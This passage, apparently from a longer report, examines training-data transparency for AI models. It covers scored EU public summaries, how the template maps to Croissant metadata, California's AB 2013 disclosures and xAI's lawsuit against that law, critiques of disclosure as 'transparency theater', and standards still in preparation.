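Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divided the template into 242 checks. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, plus a Microsoft file with a similar structure.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
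|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores need careful interpretation. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data, so it had fewer chances to lose points. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until 2027, and the file may not be an attempt at one. It is still a good example of text that fills a field without answering the question. Where the template has a question about public data, the file reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

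Blankvoort and colleagues found the template's prose format hard to assess consistently. They recommend more structured questions and a central portal for all summaries. According to Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act*, there is no single registry and each provider publishes in its own format. Maynard has converted the summaries into a table with one row per field. An online form would make this work unnecessary, and the Commission said in 2025 that it aimed to provide one.

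The Commission requires the summary by the time a model goes on the market, but the larger companies mostly waited. In mid-July 2026, Kieran Maynard found no summaries using the template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

Many more public summaries were available by the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, and that some, such as Mistral, had not even named their crawlers. A site owner needs a crawler's name to block it. In the lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

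### From the template to Croissant

A provider could store part of its summary in a Croissant record, but it would first need a record for the whole training corpus, because Croissant describes datasets, whereas the template describes the data used to train a model.

| Template item | Croissant counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Well, although a Croissant record should list the small sources too |
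| Period of crawling | `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe` | Well, if software accepts a month without a day |
| Synthetic data | `rai:hasSyntheticData`, with the generator under `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | Partly, because the definitions differ |
| Most-crawled websites | None | The list could go in free text, where software would not recognise it |
| Respect for opt-outs | None | Croissant's usage terms cover what others may do with the data, not how the provider treated other people's terms |

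Croissant's definition of synthetic data includes the helpline's menu voice, so the Croissant value is "true". The template covers only synthetic data created to train the model, so the answer there would be "no". A converter that copied the Croissant value into the template would therefore produce a false answer.

Copyright holders most need the items that have no counterpart. MLCommons could add a field for crawled domains fairly easily, since the field would hold a plain list. A description of how a crawler handles opt-outs would probably have to stay in prose.

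### Private documentation for high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Software that directs helpline callers to a department is probably not high-risk, but software that ranks emergency calls is.

Article 10 requires developers to manage their data with attention to these matters:

- design choices
- the origin of the data and how people collected them
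- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- assumptions about what the data measure
- whether enough suitable data are available
- possible biases and measures against them
- gaps that could prevent compliance

All of these call mainly for prose. The law also requires the data themselves to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors, but it gives no thresholds. A program can report that 8% of the helpline calls are in other languages, but a person has to decide whether that is sufficient for the system's purpose.

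Annex IV lists what developers must record in their technical documentation. It mentions "datasheets" and covers the data's provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning. A validator could check that a datasheet has an entry for each topic. It could also recalculate figures if the developer supplied the data. An expert would still need to judge whether the developer examined the right biases.

Authorities can demand this documentation, but developers do not have to publish it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the documentation duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

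### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it seems to cover companies that materially modify someone else's model as well as large developers. If the helpline company adapted a language model to talk to callers and offered the product in California, it would probably have to publish a summary.

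The law lists 12 topics but provides no template. The table compares these topics with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all of the company's systems together in a few paragraphs.

| Topic | Kind of answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Prose | Public data, partners' data, data from users and trainers, synthetic data |
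| How the data serve the system's purpose | Prose | They help systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Number or range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Prose | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright or public domain | Category | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some are in the public domain |
| Bought or licensed | Yes or no | OpenAI "partners" with third parties |
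| Personal information | Yes or no | Some data "may include" it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Yes or no | Some data "may include" it |
| Cleaning and processing | Prose | "A variety of techniques" |
| Collection period | Dates | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use | Date | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no | Yes |

OpenAI would score 12 out of 12 on the completeness measure, or 11 if the rater did not accept "partners" as an answer about licences. A reader still could not tell whether any particular book, website or dataset was included, or how one OpenAI system differs from another.

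Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) puts its answers under numbered headings, which makes them easier for a program to find but hardly more specific. For example, it lists the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

If someone wrote a schema for the law, a validator could check for the dates and yes-or-no answers, but it would also need definitions that the law lacks, such as what counts as a "data point". OpenAI counts tokens, while another company might count documents or images, so their numbers couldn't be compared.

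OpenAI's disclosures give different start dates for its data gathering. Its California disclosure gives approximately 2018 as the start of data collection, while its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives approximately March 2013 as the start of crawling, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The earlier date may refer to the age of web pages that somebody else collected. Only OpenAI can explain the mismatch, but a program could flag it if both documents used a typed date field.

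### Why companies disclose so little

The main argument against disclosure duties is that they expose trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over its training data law in December 2025. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the complaint describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later filing, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

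On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land (2026) explains that xAI had written about the industry in general terms without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge also rejected, for now, the complaint that "dataset" is too vague, because xAI used the word freely itself. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but that was not enough for an injunction.

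xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one judge asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. It contains no penalties of its own, and the likely route for enforcement is the state's Unfair Competition Law.

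California defends the summaries as factual information that helps consumers choose between products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues similarly. OpenAI's disclosure weakens this defence because it doesn't distinguish between the company's systems, so it does little to help consumers choose between them. More detail would help consumers more, but it would also strengthen the trade-secret claim.

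Companies also cite security as a reason to withhold details of their training data. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of how it built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Someone who knows which sites a company crawls can plant harmful text there. This risk is a fair reason to keep obscure sources private, but a weak one for withholding the largest, since any attacker can guess that crawlers visit Wikipedia.

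Cost is a more reasonable concern for small companies. The Commission lets them list only the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. Providers of older models can also leave gaps if finding the information would take disproportionate effort, as long as they explain the gaps. But the best summary in January came from a Swiss public-interest project, and a volunteer-style collaboration in Poland also produced a usable one, so large companies can hardly claim that they lack the staff.

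Companies have another reason to stay vague, which they are less likely to mention. In a lawsuit, a precise list of sources could help an author prove that a company copied their book.

### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that longer lists would not solve the problem. A list of what a dataset contains does not explain why someone included it, and people need the reasons to challenge the choice. For example, companies do not disclose how their crawlers prioritise pages, and the order can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides the points where people could have chosen differently. He calls current disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

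The section on illegal content in the Commission's template expressly excludes the choices a provider makes to improve a model's abilities. If a provider removed half its Polish text because a quality filter worked badly on Polish, the template would not require the provider to explain the filter.

But Orr's argument matters more to some readers than to others. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her website needs a list of domains first, and the company's reasons are of little use to her without it. A researcher studying why a model performs badly in Polish needs the reasons. The law requires an account of design choices and assumptions for high-risk systems, but that account goes to the authorities, so neither reader will see it.

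### Standards in preparation

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to standards. Once the EU has cited a European harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The table lists the main standards projects on data and documentation.

| Project | Status | What it defines |
|---|---|---|
| European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, from CEN and CENELEC | In preparation | Requirements in prose |
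| ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for analytics and machine learning | Parts 1 to 4 published in 2024 and part 5 in 2025 | Terms, quality measures, and requirements for management and governance, but no schema for records |
| Draft on documenting models and datasets, from the US standards institute NIST | Extended outline published in 2025 | Topics for documentation, but no schema |
| Provenance and attribution project, from the US information standards body NISO | 12-month pilot announced in October 2026 | A minimum metadata model, still to be written |

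Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 is the most useful part for automated checks, because a program can calculate some of its measures from the data. A company still has to choose which measures suit its purpose and what results are good enough. NIST calls its text a "zero draft" because it plans to give the text to standards bodies as a starting point, so a finished standard could look quite different.

NISO's (2026) project is the closest to a schema, but it is meant to track where information came from when AI systems retrieve scholarly articles to answer a question. The EU template mostly leaves out such material, because a model can use an article in an answer without having trained on it. A publisher could therefore have a machine-readable record each time an AI system quotes one of its articles, but only a paragraph of prose about whether the model was trained on them.
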